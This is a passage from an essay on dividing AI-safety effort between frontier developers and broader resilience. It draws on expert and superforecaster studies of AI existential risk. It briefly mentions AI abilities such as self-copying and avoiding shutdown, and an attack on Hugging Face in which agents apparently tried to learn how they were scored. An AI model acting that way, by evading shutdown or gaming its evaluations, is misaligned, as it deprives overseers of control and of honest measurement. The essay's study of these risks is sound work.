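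A field can divide its effort between the two strategies without each person in it doing so. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who agree on the probabilities should still specialise. Employees of frontier developers and officials in important posts should concentrate on very short timelines because they can act immediately, while high-school students should concentrate on longer ones because they could do little before 2028. In the same way, if 75 percent of a field's effort should go to developers, three people in four could work on them full-time, and nobody would have to split their week between the two strategies.

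### Why experts disagree about the risk

Estimates of S and B must rely partly on forecasts, and informed people's forecasts can differ more than a hundredfold. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks, both sides read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

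| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
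| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years do not seem to explain it either. The institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, and one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

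Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

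The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader defended such arguments, saying that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably weak if it barely changes the views of people with good forecasting records. This reply would be more convincing if those people had predicted AI well.

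These medians do not represent expert opinion in general, since the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the concerned group. The medians also do not separate superintelligence from structural causes, so they cannot be used directly in the allocation formula. But the two groups differed on timing, which matters for strategy. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, which is a reason to work with today's developers. The sceptics spread it over a thousand years, a period over which lasting institutions are more likely to help.

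Other research suggests that people disagree more about forecasts than about moral values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments of prominent optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast and traced their disagreements mainly to different expectations, causal models and ideas of intelligence and control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning about safety may have made people more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have read more about it.

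### How the forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

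This makes the sceptics' slow timelines less credible, but it does not show that the higher estimates of catastrophe are right, since a person can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about what it will do to humanity. Across all the questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

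Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) launched a regular survey of experts. The median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026.

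Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even someone who trusted a single expert completely would therefore need to plan for several outcomes.

The panel now expects somewhat faster and larger effects than it did before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports results from April and May, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defines this as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at an affordable price. Assuming the panel does come to agree, the median date was 2050, which is 20 years later than Patel's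 forecast. The panel's record is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it cannot show by how much.

The survey on major risks is more useful for deciding how to divide effort, because it asked how the speed of progress would change the danger. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

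| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is faster, which supports more work of every kind on AI risk. It does not necessarily favour focusing on developers, since the forecasters thought speed was dangerous partly because it left society less time to adapt.

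Four leading AI models gave a median estimate of 6 percent in September for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2 percent for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on the institute's test. But they were trained on what people have written about AI risk, so their estimates may partly reflect one side of the debate.

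### Evidence that would change the split

In the 2023 study, the concerned group would have learned most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or from AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. The attack on Hugging Face in July was partly the sort of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, but the agents were apparently trying to learn how they were scored, which is much less alarming than seeking power for its own sake.

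The table shows how some possible findings would change the original 75 percent share. The sizes of the changes are invented, like the other inputs.

| Finding | Change in the model | New share for developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps accelerating despite limited computing power | S rises from 6 to 9 | 82% |
| Alignment methods keep working as models become more capable | S falls from 6 to 2 | 50% |
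| Companies ignore serious warnings from outside evaluators | a falls from 1 to 0.5 | 60% |
| Organisations that adopt basic defences suffer far less harm from AI | b rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | 67% |
| Military rivalry over AI becomes much more dangerous | B rises from 4 to 7 | 63% |

Some findings would change two inputs. Successful alignment research would lower S, because there would be less risk left to remove, but it would also raise a by showing that such work is effective. If S fell to 2 and a doubled, the developers' share would be 4/(4 + 2), or 67 percent, instead of 50 percent. A narrowing gap between open-weight and leading models would probably lower a, because the companies that outsiders can influence would control less of the technology. It might also raise b if hospitals and power companies responded by improving their defences.

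Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That is sensible if the peers have found new evidence. But if most people in a group wait for one another, they can all keep the same mistaken estimate, and the same division of effort, long after the evidence has changed.
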